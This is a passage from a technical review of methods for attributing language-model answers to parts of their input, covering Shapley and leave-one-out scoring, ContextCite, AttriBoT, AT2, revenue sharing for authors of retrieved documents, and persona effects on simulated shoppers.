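Only Log Prob needs probabilities from the model under study. The other five scalarizers need only its text, and they rank the parts of an input similarly. For a small summarization model, the rank correlations among the five ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, but their correlations with Log Prob were only 0.43 to 0.58. On question answering with another model, the correlations with Log Prob were 0.44 to 0.47. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe some of the text-only scalarizers as close to log-probabilities, which seems too strong for correlations of this size. They recommend Log Prob when it is available and find that BERT is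 the best approximation otherwise.

To reduce the number of model runs, MExGen first scores whole sentences (or paragraphs or documents), then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the resulting mix of large and small units. For news articles and the larger models, the researchers split the top quarter of the sentences into phrases of up to about ten words. For question answering, where each text was a single paragraph, they split only the top sentence, into words.

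Three methods score units by deleting them, and the number of model runs each method needs grows in proportion to the number of units. Leave-one-out deletes one unit at a time. C-LIME, a version of LIME, deletes at most two or three units at a time and uses five to ten altered prompts per unit, so 30 units take 150 to 300 runs instead of LIME's default of 5,000. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by deleting a unit only together with neighbours at most two positions away.

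These shortcuts can miss the influence of repeated information. If documents A and B in the ibuprofen example were far apart in a long prompt, L-SHAP would never remove both at the same time, and both would score zero. C-LIME could remove both, but if it removes at most two units at a time, it would also miss the influence of a warning that appeared in three units.

To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring units first, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the recorded answer's value fell. The table gives the area under the curve of that fall plotted against the share of text deleted. A larger number means the highest-scoring units mattered more to the answer, but numbers are comparable only within a row. XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles to summarize, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. PartitionSHAP is the SHAP software's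 own method for text.

| Data and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | **13.8** | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | **17.4** | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | **22.4** |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | **14.7** | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | **33.2** | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | **26.4** |
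| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | **62.7** |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | **57.0** | 56.4 |

MExGen beats PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. But plain leave-one-out is never more than 2.5 points behind the best method, so most of the lead probably comes from the choice of units rather than anything specific to LIME or SHAP. For the larger models, C-LIME and L-SHAP were used only at the second stage, after leave-one-out had picked the sentences to split. The test also stays close to the full prompt, which favours methods that remove only a few units at a time. In the one comparison with a standard version of LIME that had the same units and number of runs, C-LIME did clearly better.

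The researchers also asked two models, Granite-3.3-8B and DeepSeek-V3, to rank the parts of an article by importance to the summary each had just written. With log-probability as the measure, Granite's rankings scored 9.5 on XSUM and 7.1 on CNN/DM, against about 19 and 17 for MExGen. DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, came much closer. Its rankings scored 13.5 on CNN/DM, level with leave-one-out and just behind C-LIME's 14.1. That comparison used the BART scalarizer because the researchers couldn't reliably get log-probabilities from DeepSeek-V3.

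People's preferences differed from the automated results. The researchers showed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company news articles with the important parts highlighted. 57% said the BERT scalarizer's highlighting better explained how the model had produced its summary, while 35% chose Log Prob's. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP (p = 0.011), although the two had performed almost identically in the automated tests. Although 56% preferred the mixture of sentences and phrases to whole sentences, the difference was not statistically significant.

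Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that in some cases nothing may be lost by having only the text. But picking a scalarizer by popularity would be a poor use of these results, because the participants could see an article, a summary and some highlighting but could not check what the model had relied on. The researchers list this as a limitation.

### When the answers are random

When a system picks tokens at random, the similarity value can also change each time it answers the same prompt. *llmSHAP* works out which Shapley requirements still hold with this randomness under four implementations. The last column uses the paper's formulas to give the computation required for ten features.

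| Implementation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer every time | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley value, stored answers | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three features | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

Efficiency fails when each Shapley value is calculated from new answers, because the values no longer cancel. In the ibuprofen example, v({K}) has weight +1/3 in K's Shapley value and −1/6 in each of A's and B's, so it drops out of the total. If the calculation for K draws an answer worth 1 while those for A and B each draw an answer worth 1.6, the three terms add up to −0.2 instead of 0, and the scores sum to 3.8 instead of 4.

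Storing (caching) one answer per coalition and reusing it restores the cancellation and cuts the number of calls by a factor of ten. But the explanation then makes the system look more predictable than it is. A different set of stored answers would give different scores, and a user who sees only one set can't tell how different they would be.

The sliding window computes Shapley values among three neighbouring features while keeping all other features in the prompt, then moves by one feature, repeats, and averages the results. It violates symmetry because a feature's score depends on its position. In a four-feature counterexample with a window of two, two features that contribute equally to every coalition get 1/2 and 1/4.

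The "yes" entries for symmetry and dummy are weaker than they look. *llmSHAP* proves that a feature scores zero if the observed values are the same with and without it. When answers are random, even an irrelevant feature will rarely meet that condition, because the answers with and without it are sampled separately. A user's favourite colour can therefore get a small nonzero score by chance even if it has no effect, and storing the answers doesn't prevent this.

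Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise but multiplies the number of model calls. With five answers per coalition, ten features would take 5,120 calls. Averaging doesn't restore efficiency if each calculation draws its own set of answers, but storing the averages would, because every calculation would then use the same fixed table.

For the ibuprofen question, it may be better to measure the share of sampled answers that advise against the drug than to measure similarity. Paraphrasing doesn't affect that share. Sampling 100 answers per coalition estimates it to within about ten percentage points. Three features form eight coalitions, so this takes 800 calls.

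Log-probabilities avoid most of this trouble because the recorded answer stays fixed. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated their log-odds measurements five times, open models gave identical results. Results varied for GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet. Its leave-one-out effects correlated at 0.953 between runs, and at 0.891 with a run about two months earlier. An explanation of a hosted model should therefore include the date the measurements were made.

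### Models that withhold probabilities

Some companies return log-probabilities only for the most likely tokens at each step. This is often not enough to compute the log-probability of a recorded answer, because removing an important feature can push the answer's next token off the list. Other companies return no log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their study for this reason.

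The study tested whether scores computed on an open model also hold for a closed one. The "surrogate" in its title is a stand-in language model, not the linear formula that LIME fits. The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. The researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, recorded the change in log-odds between "true" and "false", and calculated r² for each of the 55 pairs of models. An r² of 1 would mean that one model's scores, once rescaled, predict the other's perfectly.

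| Median r² over all pairs | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Agreement in leave-one-out effects | 0.451 | 0.168 |

For pairs of an open and a closed model, which matter most here, the agreement in leave-one-out effects was lower still, at 0.404 for sentences and 0.130 for words. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall, because with that variation alone, every pair could still reach an r² of at least 0.913. Some of the agreement also doesn't depend on what the removed sentence says, because two models can reach about 0.175 by reacting only to the kind of sentence removed, such as the question, and to their own answers.

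The gap between the two rows is harder to interpret, since predictions agree partly because most models answer "true" to the same questions. Among questions where the correct answer was "true" and both models got it right, agreement in predictions fell to 0.214, while agreement in leave-one-out effects was 0.559. The safer conclusion is that matching answers are poor evidence of matching scores, especially for single words. The results don't show that models generally agree on answers and disagree on reasons.

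A stand-in works better for some questions than for others. Chlenski and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, with GPT-4o. In the third of the questions where Qwen's answer depended most heavily on one sentence of the passage, that sentence was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82% of the time, against 47% for the remaining questions. Guessing would have found GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have found it 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict when the same sentence would be most influential for both models.

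Most of these favourable cases were questions that Qwen answered "true", where a single sentence usually states the fact. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences cannot reveal. Qwen was also an unhelpful stand-in for explaining the closed models' mistakes. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even within the favourable third.

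## How are scores for retrieved documents computed?

Computing exact Shapley values for ten retrieved documents takes at least 1,024 runs of the model, even if the user profile stays in every prompt. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) scored only eight product reviews per question. But each subset of the reviews needed a new summary and four ratings of that summary, so computing exact values cost about $1.30 per question with GPT-4o. At that price, it would cost more than $520 million a month for Perplexity, an AI search company that answers over 400 million questions a month.

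Leave-one-out needs far fewer runs, only 11 for ten documents. But it also needs many runs when the features are sentences, because ten documents can easily contain several hundred sentences.

### Sampling coalitions

Kernel SHAP can work from a sample of coalitions because a linear surrogate has few unknowns. With ten documents, the unknowns are ten scores and an intercept, and the runs on the reference prompt and the full prompt reduce these eleven unknowns to nine. If the model were exactly linear, nine more well-chosen runs would determine them. Real models aren't linear, so the method needs extra runs to average out the errors. If it draws coalitions in proportion to their weights, about 39% of the altered prompts contain only one document or lack only one.

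Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value more directly, but it averages each document's credit over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Each order of ten documents takes nine new runs, because all orders start from the same reference prompt and end with the same full prompt. With 100 runs, the method therefore covers about 11 orders. A truncated version saves runs by stopping partway through an order once further documents add very little.

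Kernel SHAP's regression gets more information from each run than permutation sampling does, because the value of one coalition can affect the scores of all ten documents. In permutation sampling, that value affects only the scores of the document just added and the one added next.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, fit a linear surrogate to retrieved text, usually with sentences as features. Their method has four steps.

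1. Make an altered prompt by keeping each sentence with probability 1/2 and deleting the others.
2. Run the model on it and find the probability p of the recorded answer.
3. Convert p to its logit-scaled value y, and repeat from step 1 until there are m altered prompts.
4. Fit a linear surrogate with the lasso. The coefficients are the scores.

If x_k is the row of ones and zeros for altered prompt k, the lasso chooses the intercept b and the coefficients w that minimise

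$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} (y_k - b - w \cdot x_k)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

A larger λ sets more of the coefficients to zero.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used only 32 altered prompts. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 runs, since infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The lasso favors a good fit that uses few sentences. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one, so a linear formula worked well.

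This depends on the answer drawing on few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked by counting the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. They found only a handful, both in news summaries and in answers to factual questions, even when the text was long. The count misses any sentence whose content appears elsewhere in the text. If an answer draws a little on each of thirty sentences, 32 runs would be unlikely to score them well.

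ContextCite also measures something different from leave-one-out. All coalitions are equally likely in step 1, so with unlimited runs and no penalty, the scores would be the coefficients of the equal-weight linear fit, which are Banzhaf values. With 98 sentences, about 95% of the altered prompts contain between 39 and 59 of them. The scores therefore describe how the model behaves with roughly half of the text missing. That is fine for finding the main sources, but these prompts are very different from the one that produced the answer, which contained all 98 sentences.

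### A test with ten documents

With ten documents, it is still practical to run all 1,024 coalitions and compare the shortcuts with exact Shapley values. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 100 questions from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset, and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical one. Each question came with five documents that could contribute to the answer, four on the same topic that couldn't, and one unrelated document. The researchers tested three small models (Qwen 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B) and used the log-probability of the recorded answer as the value function. They gave the sampling methods budgets of 32, 64 and 100 runs.

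Their first experiment measured how closely each method reproduced the exact Shapley values. With 100 runs, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite both reached correlations above 0.95. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the documents, was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. A τ of 0.6 means that 80% of document pairs are in the right order. Permutation sampling did worse, and leave-one-out was among the weakest methods. ContextCite did well even though it estimates a different average, so on ordinary questions the choice between Shapley and equal weights may matter less than the ibuprofen example suggests.

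Matching Shapley values only helps if those values are themselves useful, so the second experiment used a more practical test. For each question, the researchers tried every group of k documents and found the one whose removal lowered the value most. They then measured what share of that group was among each method's k highest-scoring documents. The table gives the results for Llama 8B, with the sampling methods at 64 runs. The last row gives the expected result for random scores.

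| Method | Runs | Natural Questions, k = 2 | Natural Questions, k = 5 | BioASQ, k = 2 | BioASQ, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Kernel SHAP | 64 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ContextCite | 64 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Permutation sampling | 64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Random scores | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

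Kernel SHAP with 64 runs is practically as good as the exact calculation, which takes 16 times as many runs. Going up to 100 runs hardly helps, as its score for k = 2 on Natural Questions is still 0.79. At 32 runs the score drops to 0.74, which may be acceptable if more runs are impractical. ContextCite reaches 0.82 at 100 runs, slightly above exact Shapley, which is possible because the test doesn't measure closeness to Shapley values.

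Leave-one-out looks weak on Natural Questions, where it is only slightly better than chance for k = 5. But on BioASQ it ties with ContextCite for k = 2 and beats permutation sampling, using about a sixth as many runs. The experiment doesn't show how the other methods would do with 11 runs, so we can't tell which method is best when very few runs are possible.

For k = 2, exhaustive search is also an easier way to pass this test. Ten documents form only 45 pairs, so 46 runs are enough to remove every pair and find the most damaging one with certainty, compared with the 64 runs that give Kernel SHAP a precision of 0.79. Exhaustive search is less practical for larger groups (there are 252 groups of five), but someone with a specific question about removing two documents is better off removing them directly.

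Even exact Shapley values miss about a fifth of the documents. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between documents, such as duplicates, and the ibuprofen example supports this. They also claim, less convincingly, that log-probability violates the Shapley requirements because the value of two groups of documents together isn't the sum of their separate values. The additivity requirement concerns the sum of two value functions on the same documents, so it holds for log-probability as for any other value function.

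### Cheaper leave-one-out

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed up leave-one-out for long texts. They combine several shortcuts, which save computation in different ways.

Caching avoids repeated computation. Most language models are transformers, which store intermediate results for every token. These results don't depend on later tokens, so if we remove document 6, the results for documents 1 to 5 are still valid and the model only has to process what comes after. In theory this reduces computation by about half, and in practice it made leave-one-out 1.6 times as fast. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors. The speedup is smaller for features near the start of the prompt. Many prompts put the profile before the documents, so removing an early profile field invalidates nearly all the stored results.

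Grouping reduces both the number of runs and the length of the prompts. Suppose the documents contain ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. Plain leave-one-out runs the model 100 times on 99 sentences each, or 9,900 sentences in total. AttriBoT first removes each paragraph in turn, which takes ten runs on 90 sentences each. It might then keep the two paragraphs with the largest effects, discard the rest, and remove each of the 20 remaining sentences in turn. This takes another 20 runs on 19 sentences each, which brings the total to 1,280 sentences, about an eighth as many as plain leave-one-out.

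AttriBoT assumes that a paragraph containing an important sentence will also score as important. Liu and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. MExGen also starts with large units, but it keeps the less important ones in the prompt. AttriBoT deletes them, so its final scores are computed on a much shorter prompt than the one that produced the user's answer.

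Using a smaller model of the same family as a proxy reduces computation the most. The large model writes the answer, and the small one computes how much less likely that answer becomes when each sentence is removed. On HotpotQA, scores from a proxy with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion model, and scores from a proxy with 1 billion correlated at 0.88. The squared correlations, 0.88 and 0.77, are far above the median of 0.451 that Chlenski and colleagues found for sentences across model families. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a proxy from the same family is clearly the safer choice. The small model can also discard sentences with low scores, leaving the large model to rescore only the rest. The 8-billion model's top ten sentences included 85% of the ones with unusually large effects in the large model.

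Together, the shortcuts make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, and computing the scores then takes about a thirtieth of the time it takes to generate the answer. Much of the speedup comes from the proxy, which has 1 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and so needs about a seventieth of the compute for each run.

Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT matches ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. But they measure accuracy by agreement with the large model's leave-one-out effects, which ContextCite doesn't try to estimate. The result is good evidence that AttriBoT can estimate leave-one-out effects with little compute, but it doesn't show that those effects explain answers better than ContextCite's scores do.

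Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2024) sped up the computation of Shapley values for long documents. In *TextGenSHAP*, they report scoring whole documents within seconds, and single tokens in minutes instead of hours. They used the scores to reorder retrieved passages, which improved both retrieval and the accuracy of the answers. A few seconds is fast enough for checking a complaint about one answer, but it would be a noticeable delay if every user had to wait.

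### Learning from attention weights

All of these methods repeat their computation for every new answer. AT2, the method introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), does most of its computation only once. It uses attention weights, which a transformer already computes while writing an answer. Each of the transformer's many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the head's output.

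It is tempting to average these weights over all heads and call the result importance. This works for some models and fails badly for others, because some heads copy facts from the text while others attend to seemingly unrelated words. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head. Its score for document i is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

where a_ℓh(i) is the total attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the tokens of document i, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_ℓh is the learned coefficient of that head.

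To find the coefficients, the researchers made 32 altered prompts for each of 2,000 training examples, randomly masking about half of the features in each prompt. They chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the features still present correlated as strongly as possible with the logit-scaled probability of the recorded answer. This took about 64,000 model runs. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has used less computation in total than a surrogate that needs 32 runs per answer.

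On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini, AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each answer with many altered prompts, even though plain averaging was quite inaccurate on Phi. Coefficients learned from a general dataset of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself, which is encouraging for systems whose users ask about many topics.

AT2 is fast, but its scores are somewhat harder to interpret. Its training relies on a correlation, which stays the same if we double all the scores, so the scores have no fixed unit. A document with a score of 0.4 probably matters more than one with 0.2, but we can't tell from the scores how far the answer's probability would fall if we removed either one. AT2 also needs access to the model's internals, and the operator would have to learn new coefficients after replacing the model.

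### How few runs could be enough?

AttriBoT and AT2 work well in tests but offer no guarantee. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove how many model calls it takes to approximate all n leave-one-out effects, provided the model meets a condition called stability.

The method allows a feature to be partly removed. Each feature i has a number w_i between 0 (present) and 1 (removed), and the model's attention to the feature's tokens shrinks as w_i increases. The value φ(w) then changes smoothly, so we can write it as a Taylor series around the full prompt, a sum of terms of degree one, two, three and so on. The first-degree terms come from the gradient, which a single backward pass through the model computes for all features.

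The gradient alone can underestimate the effect of a removal, because a model may still use a fact from text that is only slightly muted. The higher-degree terms correct this, but they have too many coefficients to compute. For 1,000 features, the third-degree term alone has a billion. The algorithm therefore estimates the corrections from random directions, and uses some of its calls for exact removals of the features with the least reliable estimates.

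Stability means that the higher-degree terms become small quickly. If T⁽ʳ⁾ is the array of coefficients of degree r, and its size is the square root of the sum of their squares, the condition is

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and every } r \ge 1,$$

where α(B) doesn't grow with the number of features. Under this condition, the algorithm estimates all n effects to within an error proportional to ε, with probability 0.99, using a number of calls on the order of

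$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

Once n is large enough, the number of calls no longer depends on it, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs no more calls than one of 10,000. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

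The theorem is strong, but we don't yet know whether large models are stable in this sense. The experiment used one prompt with 12 short texts and a Llama model of 1 billion parameters. One text contained the answer, that a certain coating turns blue when heated. The researchers computed the exact effect of removing that text and studied the others, whose estimated terms shrank over the first four degrees. This is consistent with stability, but it can't show that the condition holds for every degree and every prompt length. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that simply removing each of the 12 texts may be faster.

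Each call also takes more compute than an ordinary run because it has to return gradients and higher derivatives. Outside users of a closed model usually can't get these. For ten documents, the method has no advantage over plain leave-one-out, which takes 11 runs. It is interesting for token-level scores in very long prompts.

### Paying the authors

Document scores can also be used to divide money. People who get an answer directly from a search system have less reason to visit the pages it came from, so the authors lose income. Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose that the platform share part of its revenue in proportion to Shapley values. If a question earns r and the platform passes on a fraction β, the author of document i gets

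$$\beta\, r\, \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j}.$$

Ye and Yoganarasimhan use the same formula for φ as before, but with a different value function. The model writes a new summary for each coalition, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well the summary covers the relevant information. An explanation, by contrast, identifies what made the recorded answer likely, whether that answer was good or bad.

A document's score for explaining an answer can differ completely from its score for paying the author. Suppose a document wrongly claims that ibuprofen is safe with lithium, and the system tells the user to take it. The document should get a high score in an explanation, because an engineer needs to find it. A value function that measures accuracy would give it a negative score, because the answer would have been better without it. It is hard to charge an author for a negative score, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan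 suggest dropping documents with negative scores from the payment for that question.

The two methods also treat the model's existing knowledge differently. The log-probability method divides among the documents only what they add to the reference prompt's score. The payment scheme assigns a value of zero to having no documents, so it divides the whole rating among them, including credit for anything the model could have written without them.

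In one example, a user asks about the quality of a wireless controller, and the eight retrieved reviews get Shapley values of 1.83, 1.61, 1.58, 1.44, 1.25, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.17, which add up to 9. If the platform earned ten cents from the question and divided half of it among the reviews in proportion to these values, the highest-scoring review would receive about 1.02 cents and the lowest-scoring one 0.09. An equal split would give each review 0.63 cents.

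Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that, across all their test questions, equal splits are off by more than 150% on average, and splits by relevance to the question by more than 30%. These percentages exaggerate the problem, because reviews with tiny scores dominate them. In the controller example, the average error of an equal split is 112%, and well over half of it comes from the review worth 0.17. The equal split sends only 23% of the money to the wrong reviews, though that is still a lot.

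To reduce the number of coalitions to evaluate, their algorithm, Cluster Shapley, groups reviews whose embeddings are close together. It computes a Shapley value for each group and divides it equally among the group's members. If eight reviews form four groups, the algorithm evaluates 15 coalitions instead of 255. But grouping changes the payments, for the same reason that pooling documents A and B moved credit in the ibuprofen example. Ye and Yoganarasimhan include this error in their theoretical bound, and the error usually shrinks when reviews must be closer together to share a group.

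They also argue that Shapley values discourage copying, because each of several similar documents earns less. But an author who posts copies can still earn more in total. Suppose two authors each supply one version of a warning worth 3, and either version is enough. Each author gets 1.5. If one of them posts two more copies and the retriever returns all four documents, each document gets 0.75 and that author gets 2.25. Cluster Shapley has the same weakness when it divides a group's value equally. Treating all of an author's documents as a single feature would remove the incentive to copy, but the platform would have to recognise authors who use several names.

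*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) scores documents without using altered prompts. It uses a language model to divide the answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. A coalition's value is the weighted sum of the highest support score for each point among its sources. Shapley values for this function are easy to compute exactly. If three sources have support scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 for a point, the first two share 0.6 equally and the first also gets the remaining 0.3, so the three receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.

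On MuSiQUE, a dataset of two-step questions, the sources MaxShapley scored highest overlapped strongly with those human annotators had marked as relevant (0.88, where 1 means identical sets). MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens of the exact calculation, while Kernel SHAP used about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement. The order of MaxShapley's scores agreed less well with exact Shapley values based on rerunning the system. Much of the saving comes from using a simpler value function rather than estimating the original one faster.

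A good argument for the simpler function is that it scores the support for one point at a time, which avoids having to rate a slightly different answer for every coalition. Such ratings can be wrong. Patel and colleagues found two answers that readers would consider equivalent, but a language model gave them average quality ratings of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs. Repeated ratings of the same answer barely varied, so averaging several of them, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan do, would not correct such an error.

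But a document can support an answer without having influenced it. If the model already knew that ibuprofen raises lithium levels and ignored the documents, MaxShapley would still credit a document that clearly states the fact. Paying that document's author may well be fair, but telling the user that the answer came from the document would be wrong.

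## How is the influence of a user profile measured?

A retrieved document usually affects an answer by supplying a fact. A profile field can instead change how the model uses the rest of the prompt. In the ibuprofen example, K makes two general warnings relevant to one user. Scores that divide credit among the inputs can badly understate this kind of influence, so it helps to also change the profile and compare the answers.

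### An audit of simulated shoppers

Market researchers sometimes have a language model answer surveys in place of people. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) uses Shapley values to find out what these simulated respondents react to. The 2026 revision tests four open-weight models: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. In the main example, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while flight B costs $350 and takes two. The model must choose one by answering with a single letter, and the value function is the log-odds of "A" against "B". Sixteen versions of the question cover every combination of the prices and travel times, and similar sets cover hotels and smartphones.

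The models' answers depend on details that shouldn't matter. Adding four invisible characters after the question raises Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, and adding five blank lines lowers Gemma 4 12B's from 0.915 to 0.593.

Mohammadi computes Shapley values for two kinds of feature, one of which, in the edit game, is changes to a complete question. Ten of the changes are harmless, such as writing "Option" for "Flight" or replacing a comma with a semicolon, and one is a real change of $150 in flight A's price. All 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations are readable questions, so this game avoids the broken text that removal usually produces. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten harmless edits together got more credit, measured by absolute Shapley value, than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change got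 more credit on three quarters of the questions. These totals compare ten edits with one price change. For Muse Glimmer, the price change had a median credit of 1.51, while no single harmless edit had a median above 0.33.

In the word game, the features are the 49 pieces of the question itself, mostly single words, and an underscore stands in for each missing word. There are far too many coalitions to run, so Mohammadi samples 1,000 orders, which takes about 50,000 prompts per question. The attribute share is the fraction of the credit that goes to the set 𝒜 of prices and travel times:

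$$q = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in N} |\phi_i|}.$$

On the flight questions, the median share was 8.6% for Muse Glimmer, 19.1% for Qwen, 26.3% for Gemma 4 12B and 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. The highest median for any model and product was 40.1%. In the main example, the "B." at the end of "Answer with a single letter, A or B." received the most credit for Muse Glimmer.

The models clearly use the prices and times despite these low shares. Equal credit for all 49 pieces would give the four attribute values only 8.2%. Whenever one flight was better on one attribute and no worse on the other, all four models chose it with a probability above 0.9. Removing any one of the four values from the main example changes Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, although their Shapley values are only 0.03 to 0.37 in size. The Shapley values are smaller because they average over many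 prompts where most words are underscores, and a price means little in such a prompt. Mohammadi therefore reports the leave-one-out effect next to each Shapley value, which is good practice for profile fields too.

Mohammadi also repeated Qwen's word games, either replacing the underscore with nothing or with random tokens, or replacing the log-odds with a probability or its logarithm. The median attribute share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. The scores of individual words were much less stable. Under the other removal rules, only 71% to 75% of them kept their sign, and their median rank correlation with the original scores was between 0.58 and 0.67. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the attributes get a minority of the credit, but not to make a claim about one particular word.

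Grouping made a much larger difference.

| Features in the flight question | Number | Median attribute share (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| every word | 49 | 19.1% |
| phrases, such as "costs $200" | 10 | 40.8% |
| the four values, and everything else as one feature | 5 | 64.7% |

When a whole phrase is scored as one feature, its score includes credit for the words around the profile value. Positive and negative contributions cancel within a large feature that pools a lot of text. As in the ibuprofen example, the profile's share of the credit also depends on how the rest of the prompt is divided into features.

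### One cue in 1,024 wordings

Writing "costs only $200" to make the price look small can raise or lower Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight, depending on the rest of the wording. In the main example, "only" raises it from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then added the word to each of the 1,024 wordings that the ten harmless edits produce. It raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248, with an average effect of −0.01. (Muse Glimmer's log-odds mostly move in steps of 1/16, so some of the unchanged cases may be small effects that don't show up.) For both Gemma models, "only" lowered the probability in nearly every wording.

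Someone who tested a single wording could therefore have reported a framing effect, no effect or a reversed effect, each with perfectly repeatable numbers. Profile fields are also worth testing in more than one wording. If "takes lithium" gets a high score, it takes little work to rewrite the field as "current medication: lithium", reorder the profile, and check whether the score stays high.

### A large effect with 1% of the credit

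Mohammadi's most useful result for profiles comes from personas. These are descriptions of the respondent placed in the system message, which contains instructions that come before the question. The table shows Gemma 4 12B's answers to the main example.

| Persona | Probability of the cheaper flight | Attribute share | Persona's share of all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.915 | 21.2% | – |
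| "You are a consumer." | 0.562 | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| budget-conscious, compares prices | almost 1 | 45.8% | 12.6% |
| the same, plus age, job and travel habits | almost 1 | 42.5% | 8.1% |

The sentence "You are a consumer" contains nothing about the person's tastes or income, yet including it changes the model's strong preference to a nearly even split, and the sentence gets about 1% of the credit.

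Part of the explanation is the scale. In log-odds, the probability falls from 2.4 to 0.2, a change of about 2.1, which is modest for this model. The price change in the edit game had a median credit of 9.74, and whenever one flight was clearly better, the log-odds in its favor were at least 14.9. If the model had started out almost certain, the same change of 2.1 would hardly have affected the probability.

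Averaging shrinks the score further. If the sentence has its effect only when all 49 pieces of the question are present, it contributes only in the one in fifty orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is then 2.1/50, or about 0.04 in size. The other 49 pieces receive the remaining 98% of the effect, even though the effect disappears without the sentence. If the sentence needs only ten particular pieces, such as the numbers and the option letters, its value is 2.1/11, or about 0.19. The real pattern is surely messier, but when a feature changes how the model uses many others, Shapley values always split the credit for that change among all of them.

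A persona's credit can also cancel completely. In a hypothetical example, flight A's low price pushes the model toward A, and its long travel time pushes the model equally hard toward B. If a persona doubles the weight of both, the two changes cancel and the persona gets no credit.

| Features present | Value without the persona | Value with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| neither price nor time | 0 | 0 |
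| price | 3 | 6 |
| time | −3 | −6 |
| price and time | 0 | 0 |

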